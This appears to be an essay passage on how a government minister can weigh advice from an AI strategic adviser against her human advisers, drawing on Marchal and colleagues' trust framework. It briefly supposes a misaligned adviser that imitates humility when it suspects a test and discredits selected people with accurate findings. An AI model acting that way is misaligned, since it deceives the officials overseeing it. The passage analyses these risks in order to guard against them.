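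A minister who has read a good set of quotations and forecasts will want to ask the AI adviser what she should do. If users reward AI systems for answering, companies will find it hard to sell one that refuses. She can also seek a recommendation through a question that looks permitted, such as "Which of these figures matters most?", because the ranking might settle the decision. Writing down a provisional decision and her reasons before she consults the adviser would help her see afterwards what changed her mind and whether anyone checked it.

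### Human advisers have agendas too

The minister's human advisers aren't neutral either. Her chief engineer may want to protect his department's budget, and the plant's operator wants the extension. If she applied the four conditions to their strategic advice, much of it would fail too.

She has other grounds for trusting people, though. Marchal and colleagues point out that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty all support the credibility of human experts. The chief engineer could lose his career over a lie, and she can often guess what he wants. She can ask the AI the same question in a hundred separate sessions without offending it, but she can't threaten its career and may have no idea what it wants.

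Marchal and colleagues propose a framework for building comparable support around AI. They say an AI should demonstrate competence in its field, make claims that people can prove wrong, and show intellectual virtues such as honesty and humility. It should also serve people's long-term interest in thinking for themselves. They want three supports outside the AI as well: records of where content came from, secure credentials that identify each system and its developer, and "knowledge sanctuaries", or protected collections of material that humans have vetted.

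Only some of these uses still help if the adviser is misaligned. A strategic adviser can be highly competent and can imitate humility whenever it suspects a test. The minister could learn from its credentials who built it, but not what it is trying to do. Claims that people can prove wrong are more useful. If the adviser has to state that its conclusion about the welds fails once a crack is deeper than four millimetres, engineers can measure the cracks. They should also check that four millimetres is the right limit. A knowledge sanctuary helps for the same reason as the ministry's closed archive.

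An AI adviser can also change how people treat their human advisers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a healthcare experiment in which patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied overall and less inclined to follow medical advice than patients without it. Their doctors also found them less compliant, but easier to communicate with and clearer about their symptoms. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to the defensive guardrails that developers train into AI, and notes that developers' objectives may differ from the health system's. The minister's AI could similarly make her less willing to listen to her chief engineer, even if nobody intended it to.

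The adviser could also help her judge the chief engineer. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI could examine human experts' advice for conflicts of interest. If the adviser reports that the engineer used to work for the plant's operator and cites the staff register, an official can check the register. If it reports that he has no conflicts, she shouldn't trust him any more than before. She should also decide whom the adviser investigates, because if it looked only into the people who favour closure, it could discredit them with accurate findings.
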